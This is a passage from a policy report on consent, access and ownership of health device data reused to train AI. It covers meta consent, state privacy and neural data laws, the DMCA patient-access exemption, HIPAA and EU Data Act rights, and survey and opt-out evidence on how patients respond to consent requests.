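| Meta consent | A list of research types with four possible answers for each | Once, plus reminders, plus 24 requests if the patient chose "always ask" for commercial research |

Ploug and Holm tested meta consent with an app in Denmark. In May 2016 a polling company invited 1,000 adults, and 221 completed the choices, half of them in less than four and a half minutes. About 77% said the choices were easy or very easy to understand, though the researchers did not test participants' understanding. Participants were somewhat better educated than Danes in general and probably more comfortable with apps, so the figures may overstate how well the design would work for the general population.

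Their answers depended heavily on who would do the research. For public research, 30% wanted to be asked each time and 45% would always allow it. For private commercial research, 62% wanted to be asked each time and 15% would always allow it. Very few refused outright, even for companies (4%).

The system would also need a way to store these choices and send the requests. Denmark could link such a system to its national identity numbers and official electronic mailboxes. A heart monitor vendor could use its own app, but a radiology vendor has no such channel to patients and would have to go through the hospital.

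### When patients tire of the question

People who face too many consent requests may start to accept or refuse them out of habit, which Ploug and Holm call routinisation and which is also known as consent fatigue. Consent given out of habit doesn't protect patients. Some patients don't want the information at all. *A review of attitudes towards the reuse of health data* found two European studies in which some respondents considered it unnecessary or even burdensome.

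One reply is that technology has made it easy to ask patients for consent. *Informed consent and registry-based research*, an article on a Danish circumcision registry, suggests using email, phone apps and websites. This answers the objection about postage and staff time, but it may make consent fatigue worse, because a vendor that can ask at almost no cost has little reason to limit its requests.

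Meta consent is a better reply, since patients who dislike requests can switch them off. But most of the Danish participants chose to be asked about commercial research, so a device company would still have to send them a request for every project. They might well tire of these requests, even if the choice sounded sensible during set-up. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* also points out that someone who asks for no further contact may miss a study they would have liked to join.

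Fatigue is therefore a strong objection to seeking specific consent for dozens of projects, but a much weaker one to Larrauri and colleagues' proposal, which adds one question at the start of treatment and presumably another if the company later wants to build something different. People may also mind not being asked more than being asked. In the Quebec survey *Citizens, Research Ethics Committee Members and Researchers’ Attitude Toward Information and Consent*, most citizens supported reuse if researchers informed them and asked their permission, but fewer than half did if researchers only informed them.

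### Washington State's My Health My Data Act

The closest law for health data in general is the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023). It covers health information that could reasonably be linked to a person, including vital signs and "bodily functions". Consent must be a clear and specific opt-in. A company can't get it by having people accept general terms of use, close a window or respond to a deceptive design.

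A company that sells a heart-rhythm watch directly to the public may collect the data it needs to provide the service the customer asked for. To collect data for anything else, it needs consent to a specified purpose, and if that purpose is missing from its privacy policy, it must make a new disclosure and get new consent. Training a model for the company's next product would probably count as a separate purpose, though the company could argue that a better model is part of the service.

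Sharing the recordings with another company for that company's research would require a separate consent from the one for collection. The request must state specifically how the recipient will use the data and how the customer can withdraw.

Selling the recordings requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and the purpose. The authorisation expires after a year, and the seller may not make the watch or its service conditional on signing. A sale includes any exchange for something valuable, so free use of the buyer's model, like the licence the University of Chicago received from Google, would probably count as payment.

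These rules would give heart-monitor patients most of what supporters of separate consent want, but the Act's exemptions remove nearly all of those protections. The Act does not apply to health information protected by HIPAA, to data de-identified from that information under HIPAA's standard, or to limited data sets used as HIPAA requires. It also exempts much research that follows ethics rules. Recordings from a device that a clinic implants and monitors will normally be protected by HIPAA, so a patient with an implanted monitor can have weaker consent rights than someone who buys a watch in a shop.

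The rules on de-identification have the same gap. The company that sells the watch must publicly commit not to re-identify its customers' data and must bind every recipient by contract to the same commitment, while a hospital that de-identifies scans under HIPAA has to do neither.

### State laws on neural data

Several states have added rules for neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity, such as brain waves recorded by a headset. Colorado passed the first such law in 2024, and Pluribus News (2026) counted five by mid-2026. Delaware has since become the sixth state. The table draws on Victory's comparison of the first four laws and on the texts or official summaries of the later ones.

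| State | What the law does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Requires consent before a company processes neural data | Covers only data used, or intended for use, to identify someone |
| California | Lets people limit what companies do with neural data | No opt-in, and the stricter rules apply only when a company infers characteristics from the data |
| Connecticut | Requires opt-in consent | Covers only the brain and spinal cord |
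| Montana | Requires separate consent for uses beyond the primary purpose | May cover only organisations that handle genetic data |
| Vermont | Declares a right to "mental and neural data privacy" | Sets no consent rule |
| Delaware | Requires opt-in consent | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Connecticut also requires companies to say in their privacy notices whether they will use personal data to train large language models, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind*. Delaware's new law treats an inference as sensitive when a company uses it to reveal or identify a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) requires an advisory council to propose protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

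None of these laws gives heart-monitor patients much protection. The implant measures the electrical activity of heart muscle rather than nerves, and Montana's law expressly excludes physical effects of nerve activity, such as breathing rate. Victory criticises such exclusions because a company can often learn the same things from the excluded data.

The privacy laws that Colorado, California, Connecticut and Delaware amended also generally exempt information protected by HIPAA. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) states that health privacy laws already regulate devices in medical settings and that the gap was in consumer products. But those health privacy laws don't give patients the choice that Colorado now gives consumers.

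Montana's law comes closest to closing this gap. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute* (2025) explains that the law exempts HIPAA data only if the patient has given separate informed consent to their collection, use and dissemination, and can see the data, delete them and revoke consent. A hospital that records brain waves might therefore need separate consent. However, legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law and kept its old definition of the organisations it covers, which Victory thinks may have been an oversight. The definition might cover a hospital that runs genetic tests but not a company that makes only brain monitors.

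Congress could override much of this. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that the proposed federal SECURE Data Act would prevent states from setting stronger protections.

### Who is responsible once the patient has signed

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) relies on consent, but it includes a finding that people who agree to a narrow use of neural data "are unlikely to be fully aware" of what they are sharing. If so, a consent form can protect the company more than the patient. When something goes wrong, the company can point to the signature, which makes it look as if the patient accepted a risk that nobody could have explained.

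Supporters can reply that consent should add to a company's duties without replacing any. EPIC asks for limits on data and better security as well as consent. Larrauri and colleagues want patients to help lead the oversight of these systems by taking seats on governance boards, on panels that audit algorithms and on committees that review the ethics of data use. Patient groups such as the National Alliance on Mental Illness could help fill the seats. Larrauri and colleagues don't say whether such a board could stop a project that individual patients had agreed to. Without that power, it could do little about harm to people who had refused.

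Some states have begun to ban certain transactions even when the patient consents. Since 30 June 2026, New Jersey has prohibited companies of any size from selling sensitive data, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Venable sees a trend towards bans on selling or sharing such data regardless of consent. A ban spares patients from judging risks they can't assess, but it takes the decision away from those who would have agreed. A ban on sales alone would not stop a vendor from training its own model on recordings it already holds.

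## The view that patients should hold and control their device data

Patients who can sign or refuse every consent form may still never see the data their devices record. Many implants send data to the clinic and the manufacturer but give the patient little or none of it. Rowe (2018) points out in *Sharing Data* that others, including the government, may be able to obtain data that the patient cannot read directly. Some patients object to this unequal access more than to any particular reuse of the data. They want a usable copy of their own data and the freedom to give it to another doctor, a research project or nobody. The EU's Data Act comes closest to this view, although it often puts someone other than the patient in control.

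### Hugo Campos and his defibrillator

Hugo Campos, a Californian with an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle, has had an implanted defibrillator since 2007. The implant corrects dangerous heart rhythms, if necessary with a painful shock. According to KCUR's *Patients Crusade For Access To Their Medical Device Data* (2012), the Medtronic device could transmit data twice a day, but only to his doctor. To see the data, Campos had to make an appointment and ask for a printout.

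Campos had a practical use for his implant's recordings. He had logged his light-headed spells in a phone app and found that scotch and caffeine seemed to trigger his abnormal rhythms, MIT Technology Review reported. The log couldn't show whether his heart was actually beating abnormally during a spell, but the recordings could.

David Steinhaus, one of Medtronic's medical directors, told KCUR that the company accepted the idea of patient access in principle but worried that patients would misread highly technical data and become anxious. Campos answered that he should at least have the chance to try. After he complained to Medtronic's chief executive on Twitter, the company gave his clinic a script that exported reports in a format software can read. In *Twitter helps data liberation advocate Campos to a small victory*, Versel describes the result as incomplete because each file covered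 only what had changed since the last report. Versel also says Medtronic was cautious because the data might have competitive value.

Campos still had trouble getting his data after that concession. The Coalition of Medical Device Patients and Researchers' *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), which he and three other patients and researchers submitted to the US Copyright Office, describes more than 70 emails since 2014, after which he still had no reliable way to get his implant's reports. It adds that he has opted out of remote monitoring for now because the system gives him no direct access. Opting out gives him some control, but it could harm him if it also means that his clinic learns of a problem later. He has obtained at least some of the data, since Pulse+IT's *How Hugo Campos Built the Healthcare Tools the System Never Gave Him* lists a website with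 long-term data from his defibrillator.

Two other members of the coalition have practical reasons for wanting access to their data. Kayvan Zahiri depends on a home ventilator that records airway pressures, breathing volumes and every alarm, but gives patients no way to access this history. Karen Sandler has a defibrillator whose manufacturer has reduced its presence in the United States. The main hospitals in her city lack the equipment to read the device, so she relies on the company's one local representative.

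The coalition argues that AI has made access more valuable because patients can now build their own tools for interpreting data. Campos did something similar when, without writing code, he directed an AI assistant to build a program that connects to his medical record, according to ACM's *Keynotes*. Such tools weaken Medtronic's objection that patients would not understand the data, though they can also misread a heart signal.

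### A copyright exemption for reading one's own device

Some patients try to read the data on their devices without the manufacturer's help. In the United States, this used to carry a risk under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally bans breaking a digital lock, such as encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. A manufacturer could argue that a compilation of device data was such a work, even if the data came from the patient's own body.

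Campos, Sandler and two security researchers asked for a DMCA exemption and won it in 2015. The official case for it gave the example of a patient who learns at an appointment that their glucose spiked three weeks ago. The patient probably won't remember what they were doing and can't act on the information. According to Sellars (2015), in *DMCA Exemption Granted for Med Device Research, Patient Access to Data*, the first version was narrow: the patient had to do the work personally and could only listen to wireless signals that the device was already sending.

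Later changes removed both limits. The current text, which the Librarian of Congress renewed in the Federal Register (2024), also covers someone acting on the patient's behalf and no longer requires passive listening. It runs until October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The patient-data exemption should therefore continue until October 2030 if the Librarian agrees.

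The exemption removes only one legal threat. It provides no defence under HIPAA, computer-fraud law or FDA rules, and it does not require manufacturers to unlock anything. It also leaves in place a separate ban on supplying tools for breaking digital locks, so a patient who works out how to read an implant may not be free to give the software to others, and most patients could not use the exemption without such help.

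### What US patients can ask for

HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their health information from providers and insurers, normally within 30 days. The right covers the "designated record set", as defined in the rule text reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. For a clinic, this means medical and billing records and any other records it uses to make decisions about individuals, including records a contractor holds for it. Some quality-improvement, safety and business records fall outside the set even if they contain patients' information, according to HHS guidance quoted in Holland & Hart's *HIPAA patient access and designated record sets*.

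A patient with Abbott's heart monitor should therefore be able to access the episodes that a clinician reviewed, even though they are on Abbott's server. Versel reports a narrower view, that device data enter the record only once a doctor has signed off on a report. That may describe what clinics do, but the definition has no signature requirement.

The episodes that Abbott's AI removes are a harder case. The clinic can say it did not use them to make a decision, because no clinician saw them. The patient can reply that hiding an episode from the clinician was itself a decision about the patient's care. The patient's argument seems better, at least where the AI removed a true episode, but the definition does not settle the question. The patient would probably have no right to a copy that Abbott kept only for its own research, because Abbott would not be holding it for the clinic.

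Patients who buy a device themselves may have no right under HIPAA to its data, since many manufacturers are neither health care providers nor providers' contractors. Duan and Morten (2024), in *Patient Access to Health Device Data*, quote HHS as saying that such companies "are not obligated by a statute or regulation" to give people their data. They think California's consumer privacy law may fill part of this gap for Californians, but describe the theory as untested.

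Patients can also ask the manufacturer for their data. The FDA's *Manufacturers Sharing Patient-Specific Information from Medical Devices with Patients Upon Request* (2017) says manufacturers may share it, generally without a new FDA review. The data can include recordings, alarms, malfunctions and what a clinician entered into the device. The FDA recommends that manufacturers who share it give the patient everything available up to the latest measurement and advise them to take questions to their clinician. But the guidance doesn't give patients a right to the data, and it doesn't cover a manufacturer's interpretations unless the device normally reports them to the patient or clinician. Abbott could share a removed episode under this guidance, but the model's classification of the episode as false might not be covered.

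### The glucose reading and the advice based on it

The Data Act makes sharing device data a legal duty rather than the manufacturer's choice. Under Article 4, a user who cannot get data directly from a connected product can request them from the company that holds them. The company must provide the data free of charge, in a machine-readable format and of the same quality as its own, continuously and in real time where relevant and technically feasible. Article 5 lets the user have the data sent to someone else, such as another clinic or a company that offers a second analysis. Neither the user nor the recipient may use the data to develop a competing connected product. Taylor Wessing's *Impact of the Data Act on medical and health devices* (2025) notes that a company whose data are misused in this way can demand that the data be deleted and the infringing goods destroyed, and can claim damages.

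The duty covers raw data, data processed enough to be understandable, and details such as the device's status. It excludes derived insights, including diagnoses and treatment recommendations, according to EHA's *New EU legislation revolutionizes healthcare data access*. For example, a glucose monitor's sensor produces an electrical signal, which software converts into a glucose level. The company must share that reading. If another program uses the reading to suggest an insulin dose, the Data Act does not require the company to share the suggestion.

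The GDPR's right of access can also cover conclusions about an identifiable person, because these are personal data too. The table applies when the patient bought the monitor and uses it.

| Data from the monitor | Data Act | GDPR right of access |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the sensor | Yes, if the company can readily obtain it | Yes, if the controller holds it |
| Glucose reading | Yes | Yes |
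| Time of the reading and battery status | Yes | Yes, if linked to the patient |
| Suggested insulin dose | No | Probably, if the controller has stored it |
| Program that calculated the dose | No | No |

The exclusion matters most for AI-enabled devices, because the model's output is often a conclusion derived from the data. A patient with a heart monitor could use the Data Act to get the signal from a suspicious episode but still not learn whether the AI had classed the episode as real. They could still send the signal to another company for a second opinion, which may be more useful than the first model's answer.

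The Data Act also requires manufacturers to design connected products so that the user can get the data easily, securely and by default, and directly from the product where that is relevant and technically feasible. This duty applies to products placed on the market after 12 September 2026. In EU product law, that date normally applies to each unit rather than to the model, so a monitor that Abbott first supplies in December 2026 must comply even if the design is older. An implant already in someone's chest does not need a redesign, but its user can still request data under Article 4. Since direct access is required only where feasible, a manufacturer may often be able to comply through an app or website.

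### When the hospital is the user

The EU Data Act gives these rights to the "user", which for an implant is normally the hospital that bought it. CMS's *Adapting to the new EU Data Act* explains that the hospital can request the recordings from the manufacturer only if it has a valid basis under the GDPR for receiving the patient's personal data.

Someone who buys a glucose monitor at a pharmacy has a much stronger claim to the device's data than a patient whose hospital bought their implant, even though the implant is inside the patient's body. The implant patient may also become a user by registering for an app, but if the implant sends its data through a bedside transmitter, there may be no app to register for.

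Otherwise the patient has to ask the clinic, as the controller, for a copy under the GDPR. The clinic normally has a month to answer and can take up to two more months for complex requests. The hospital may be entitled to the same data from the manufacturer in real time. A file that arrives a month later would probably be about as useful as Campos's printouts to a patient trying to link a dizzy spell to a heart rhythm.

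The GDPR also has a right to data portability, which lets people receive their data in a machine-readable format and have it sent elsewhere. But this right applies only if the controller relies on consent or a contract, and many hospitals rely on other legal grounds for treatment, so it often won't help patients. A simple remedy would be for hospitals to give patients the access that hospitals have as users under the Data Act. The Act does not forbid this, and hospitals could insist on it when they negotiate the purchase of a device.

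### Security, battery life and recertification

Manufacturers opposed parts of the draft Data Act. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2022), argued that compulsory sharing could compromise the safety, security and performance of devices, and that some products might need recertification. The final Act partly addresses these concerns by letting a company and a user agree to restrict access that would undermine a product's legally required security and seriously endanger someone's health or safety. If the hospital is the user, though, it can agree to such a restriction without asking the patient.

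Battery life is a serious concern for implants because replacing a battery can mean another operation, so the Copyright Office limited the 2015 exemption to passive listening. Sellars replied that opponents had shown a problem only for patients who access an implant continually, and that glucose monitors and insulin pumps often use ordinary replaceable batteries.

Much of this dispute concerns access to the device itself, but Abbott's implant already sends its recordings to a server. Downloading a copy from there uses none of the implant's battery and gives attackers no new route to the implant. The download could still expose data if someone stole the patient's password, and changes to the server software might need regulatory review because that software can be part of the medical device. These concerns justify building the download carefully but not withholding it, particularly since Duan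 and Morten point out that manufacturers' own databases are attractive targets for attackers.

Medtronic's worry about confusing patients is harder to dismiss. The recordings include many false alarms before Abbott's AI filters them, and a patient who saw the full list might panic or call the clinic about each one. Showing the AI's label and the clinician's correction beside each episode would help. But the Data Act lets companies withhold derived conclusions such as the AI's label, so a patient could receive the full list without the labels that explain it.

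### Whether patients should own the data

Patients with access get a copy of their data, but the vendor keeps one too. Some patients therefore go further and claim that the data belong to them. Campos told Versel that his defibrillator "is paid for and it's part of me". Manufacturers sometimes claim the opposite. Duan and Morten note that AdvaMed opposed the 2015 exemption partly because patient access "poses trade secrecy concerns".

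Duan and Morten reject the manufacturers' claim. Copyright does not protect facts, and a heart rate is a fact. A trade secret must be secret and gain its value from secrecy, but companies already share these data with clinicians, and the data become more valuable when researchers combine them. The argument about value seems too strong for a large collection. A million labelled heart recordings may be worth a great deal to a vendor because its rivals lack them, though giving one patient their own recordings would not reveal that collection.

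If nobody can own the fact that a heart paused for four seconds, the patient can't own it either. To own their data, patients would need a new kind of property right, and the law professor Barbara Evans doubts that it would achieve much. In *Much Ado About Data Ownership* (2011), Evans argues that people expect ownership to give them a veto, but the law often lets others use private property without the owner's agreement. The state can take land for a road, for example, if it pays compensation. Property rights in health data would probably have similar exceptions for public purposes, leaving patients with roughly the protection that research rules and HIPAA already give them. Evans thinks the debate should be about which public uses of private data are appropriate.

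Another problem with ownership is that owners can sell. A vendor could ask patients to transfer ownership of their data in terms of service that few people read, and patients who agreed might have less control than they do now. Privacy rights, such as the right of access under the GDPR, are safer in this respect because patients keep them after agreeing to a use of their data.

The case for sharing profits is easier to sympathise with. The University of Chicago received a licence to use Google's models in return for its patients' records, while the patients received nothing. John Moore, whose cells became a commercial cell line, wanted a share of the profits, but the California Supreme Court refused to treat him as the owner of the cells after their removal. For device data, the sums would usually be small. If a vendor set aside $10 million for a million recordings, patients would receive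 $10 per recording, before deducting the cost of finding and paying them. Payment might also put more pressure on poorer patients to agree to uses they dislike.

A collective return may be more realistic. Duan and Morten propose a public repository to which patients could send anonymised device data, alongside a legal right of access and common technical standards. Any researcher could then use the data, including those who want to check whether a manufacturer's device works as advertised. Unlike the EHDS, the repository would contain only what patients decided to contribute, so it would probably be smaller and less representative. It would also not affect the copies that vendors already hold.

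## What happens when patients are told more and asked to agree

Each view on reusing patient data depends on a guess about how patients behave. Supporters of separate consent expect patients to want a choice and to use it sensibly once someone explains the arrangements. Opponents expect the explanation to confuse patients, and refusals and unanswered requests to leave gaps in the data.

In five focus groups in Ireland, reported in *If it wasn't for us, there would be no data* (Bedenik, Geaney and colleagues, 2025), a patient said that patients had to take back power over their data, while a healthcare professional warned that "the moment patients opt out, the whole dataset becomes unrepresentative". Part of this disagreement is about values, which no survey can settle. The rest depends on how many patients refuse, who they are and how much worse a model becomes without their data.

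### The New York consent study

The most direct evidence comes from research on AI tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied a pilot of such tools at one large academic health centre in New York City. They contacted 34 clinicians who had tried the tools, and 18 let the researchers observe them at work and interview them. The researchers also used Dscout, a commercial app for recruiting study participants, to find 103 patients of the centre who said they had already experienced such a tool. Each patient completed a 60-minute survey for $30.

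The survey tested a brief consent request and an expanded one. Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) agreed to the technology's use after receiving basic information about it. Only 57 (55.3%), about a third fewer, agreed after receiving details of its AI features, the data storage and the companies involved.

Of the 103 patients, 61 (59.2%) did not want the vendor to have their data. Since 57 agreed to the expanded request, at least 15 must have accepted the tool despite objecting to the vendor having their data. A single yes-or-no question could not record that objection, but a separate question about the vendor's own use of the data, like the one Larrauri and colleagues want for therapy transcripts, would have.

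Patients wanted fairly basic information. At least 96% rated each of these as important to their decision: how the clinic would use the audio, where it would go and who would have access. Knowing about a recording can also change what people say. In the survey, 35.0% expected to censor themselves when talking about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. This problem applies mainly to devices that record speech, since patients can't censor a signal such as a heartbeat.

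The clinicians had practical objections to asking patients for consent. One called explaining the data use and getting consent "a waste of time" in a short visit. Another found that the question made some patients suspicious, and a third doubted that anyone wanted "to say no to their doctor to their face". If these clinicians are right, asking can lead some patients to refuse who had not been worried, and others to agree despite their worries. Many clinicians also did not know how the vendor stored the data, so they would have struggled to explain it to patients.

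Lawrence and colleagues recommend that clinics ask patients to opt in, separately from the general consent to treatment. Patients would get information before the visit and another chance to ask questions just before the recording starts.

The fall from 81.6% to 55.3% is good evidence that details affect patients' answers, but it does not reliably predict what patients would do in a clinic. The patients were fairly young (37 on average), spoke English, and most had been to college. They answered hypothetical questions in an app, with no doctor waiting and nothing to lose by refusing. Both percentages are out of 103, so the same people apparently answered both versions, and someone who reads a longer request after a shorter one may wonder why the first left things out. The expanded version also added several facts at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of the company's involvement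 from that of storage or the AI itself.

A patient can easily do without AI-drafted notes, but someone who keeps fainting may need a regulated device such as a heart monitor. A heart signal is also less private than a conversation. These differences suggest that fewer patients would refuse a heart monitor than AI-drafted notes after reading the details, though they might still refuse to let the monitor's vendor reuse the data if asked about that separately.

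### Why almost nobody refused at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, has used similar note-taking tools in California. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when staff followed a standard procedure, such as putting up a sign or explaining the tool aloud. In New York, 44.7% did not agree to the expanded request.

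Extra information can explain only part of this gap, because 18.4% of patients in New York were unwilling even after a brief request. The difference between 0.5% and 18.4% is most likely due to the default. With a sign, patients who object have to speak up, whereas the patients in New York were asked and had to choose an answer.

*Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan* examined record sharing between care providers and found that 95.0% of respondents consented when agreement was the default. That was 2.2 to 3.2 times the rate under opt-in, which implies an opt-in rate of roughly 30% to 43%. But 29.1% continued their visits despite concerns, and another 17.4% considered changing hospitals depending on the answers to their questions. The consent rate therefore did not reflect the doubts of nearly half of these respondents.

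Several other differences probably lowered the figure at Kaiser. Patients there were dealing with their own doctor, whom many trust and most would not want to offend. Some New York clinicians avoided using the tool with patients they sensed "won't like it", and if Kaiser's clinicians did the same, the patients most likely to object never had a chance to refuse. The Kaiser evaluation also counted uses rather than patients, so someone who came ten times without objecting may have been counted ten times.

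The Kaiser figure is strong evidence that telling patients about a recording need not disrupt care, but it is much weaker evidence about whether patients would accept reuse by the vendor.

### What patients know and want to know

Most Americans want to hear about AI in their care, but few know whether they have encountered it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Of those surveyed, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI. The share who wanted to know ranged from 81% for analysing scans to 56% for scheduling appointments. Most (63%) wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

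Only 16% of respondents said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 46% were not sure. *Disclosure Without Control* (2026), a newsletter article by the physician Sam Ashoo, compares this with two other surveys. In one, 81% of doctors reported using AI in their practices, including 9% who were not sure which uses applied to them. In the other, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems in 2024. The surveys measured different things, as Ashoo warns, but patients who don't know that software read their scan would not know to ask where the scan went.

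Ashoo also quotes a test by Mello and colleagues for when clinicians ought to notify patients, based on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients have a real opportunity to act on what they learn. Under that test, clinicians would not have to tell patients about scheduling software, though 56% of Americans want to hear about it. The test suits data reuse poorly, because training a model on an old scan poses no physical risk to the patient. Its second criterion is more useful here, because a notice about reuse gives patients a real opportunity to act only if they can also refuse.

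The Pew survey covered the use of AI but not where the data goes. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) dealt more directly with devices in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*. They ran online focus groups with 42 US patients, using short stories about a smartwatch that reads heart signals, a stethoscope that classifies murmurs and two hospital or recovery monitors. Twenty-eight participants thought it important to hear about every use of AI in their care, and the other 14 were neutral or thought it unimportant. Participants wanted to know who made the tool, partly to judge its reliability.

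One of them also wanted to know that "people like me have been represented" in the tests. This wish can conflict with a right to refuse, because refusals can leave groups like theirs out of the data.

Canadians raised more specific fears. Davis, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data*, interviewed 195 people about software that would infer facts such as a patient's income or ethnicity from medical records. Many wanted to give fully informed consent first, and most of those described an opt-in. Participants worried that companies would use the data for their own purposes or that the police would obtain it, and one expected to become more guarded with every healthcare provider. Another objected to software that might affect their own care but did not mind its use for statistics. That distinction favours reusing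 data for training, where the result concerns no particular patient.

### Care teams, universities and companies

Patients' answers depend heavily on who will receive the data, as they did in the Danish test of meta consent. In New York, 74.8% of the patients asked were comfortable with their own doctor using the recording tool, but most did not want the tool's vendor to have their data.

Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* describes a survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026. About half supported NHS partnerships with universities and researchers, 42% supported partnerships with pharmaceutical companies, and 35% supported partnerships with technology companies. Support for each of the first two had fallen by six percentage points since the previous survey a few months earlier.

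Many respondents to a Canadian survey of 6,904 people wanted to be asked before their health data was used, even if it was de-identified. *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* (Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas, 2025) reports that 64.7% were comfortable with scientists using their data for AI research if they had given informed consent, but only 47.4% were comfortable with scientists using de-identified data without consent. Many respondents evidently minded something other than being identified, which AdvaMed's argument treats as the main harm. The question was about scientists, and the British figures suggest that people would have been less comfortable with a vendor using their data.

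In the Irish focus groups, experts in data protection and ethics attributed part of the unease about companies to the fact that a patient may take part in a trial and then be unable to get the resulting drug because the Irish health service does not fund it. Participants from industry were uneasy too. One asked whether it was ethical to use aggregated data without explicit consent, and the group suggested that impartial gatekeepers should decide. Some patients wanted drug makers to help fund patient organisations, so patients were not against companies as such. One patient doubted that they would want to know every time someone used their data.

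More people may say they object to sharing their data than actually refuse, as a recent case in England shows. Palantir, a US data company, supplies the Federated Data Platform, which the NHS uses to connect its data. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* reports an August 2026 letter in which a minister expressed concern about mistrust of the company and said opt-outs had recently risen by about 60,000 over four months. That is about 0.1% of England's population. In the May survey, a third of respondents remembered news about Palantir, and 41% of those, or roughly 14% of the sample, said it had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covered the whole UK and included people who had already opted out, but the size of the gap is another reason to doubt that New York's hypothetical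 refusals would all happen in practice.

### How many agree when the request is real

*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which researchers asked people for permission to reuse their routine health records, excluding studies that posed the question hypothetically. Across 13 opt-in studies, 84% of the 72,418 people approached agreed. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8% did not opt out.

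The 84% should not be taken as typical, because nearly half of the people came from a single US telephone survey about children's vaccinations, and the rates in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%. Agreement varied with how the researchers asked. About 90% of people agreed when asked during registration or intake, 85.5% when asked aloud, and 56.5% when asked by post. Reminders seemed to help, as the review's counts give a rate of 61% for postal studies that sent them and 53% for those that did not. The rate was also higher for broad consent than for consent to one study (90.1% against 79.2%), though these figures come from different studies that asked in different ways.

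Only one study directly compared opt-in with opt-out. Researchers in South Australia who wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one or the other. In the opt-in group 21.3% agreed, while 95.6% of the opt-out group stayed in. Every mother in the opt-in group who replied said yes. The other 444 did not reply, so it is unknown what they wanted.

The consent rate in a Minnesota study also depended on how patients who did not reply were counted. Researchers wrote to 2,463 patients, and very few of the 2,023 who answered refused. State law at the time treated silence as permission, so the consent rate was about 97%. If the law had treated silence as refusal, the same replies would have given a rate of about 79%.

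These studies predate the current generation of AI tools, and most sought consent only to review records. They still weaken the claim that asking for consent ruins a data set, at least for devices with an app, because a question at registration resembles the hospital intake forms that about 90% of people accepted. But registration may be a bad time to think about such a request. An Irish patient described getting a consent form on the day of surgery, when people are already under stress. A high consent rate at such a moment is good for the data but does not show that patients understood the request.

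### Who goes missing

Some groups of patients are less likely than others to opt in. De Man and colleagues found that people who agreed were more likely to be men and to have more education, income and social status. In the Australian trial, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. With the opt-out, education and income made no significant difference. In the Canadian survey, people with lower incomes were also less comfortable with AI research on their data, whether or not anyone asked for consent.

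For a medical model, losing sicker patients is a bigger worry. De Man and colleagues describe a New Zealand breast cancer register for which clinicians asked patients in person. About 90% of those with invasive cancer agreed, but the cancer had spread in 13% of the patients who were left out, compared with 3% of those who agreed. Applied to the register's 9,244 invasive cases, these figures mean that about a third of the patients whose cancer had spread were missing. Some of them may never have been asked, because the register did not distinguish refusal from a clinician's failure to ask. Better clinic routines might have recovered those patients without a change to the consent rule.

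Mental illness may have a similar effect. In a Dutch study of an epilepsy drug, people who also took antidepressants were less likely to consent. *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, a focus group study, found that people with mental illness set stricter conditions for accepting an opt-out than people with physical illness did. This finding is only suggestive, because opinions varied widely in both groups.

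### England's opt-out

England lets patients opt out of the use of their confidential records for research and planning. In June 2021, after the government announced a central database of family doctors' records, 1.34 million people opted out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, calculate that the share of registered patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. It has risen slightly since, to 5.40% in November 2024, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, and 5.62% at the end of May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data.

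The 94% of people who have not opted out did not necessarily choose to share their data. In the May 2026 survey, 36% did not know that they could opt out and 21% were unsure. Another 27% thought they had already opted out, about five times the official rate. Some of that gap may come from the online sample, but many of these people are probably mistaken, and researchers may be using their records against their wishes. This group was more confident than average in the NHS's data security, but because most of them may never have opted out, the finding may not hold for people who did. The EHDS will also rely on an opt-out, so European countries could face the same problem.

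Tazare and colleagues found that women opted out more often than men (5.53% against 4.41%), and people in their thirties more often than any other age group. In June 2021, local opt-out rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, with no clear link to poverty. The health of people who opted out is unknown, because opting out removes the records that would show it.

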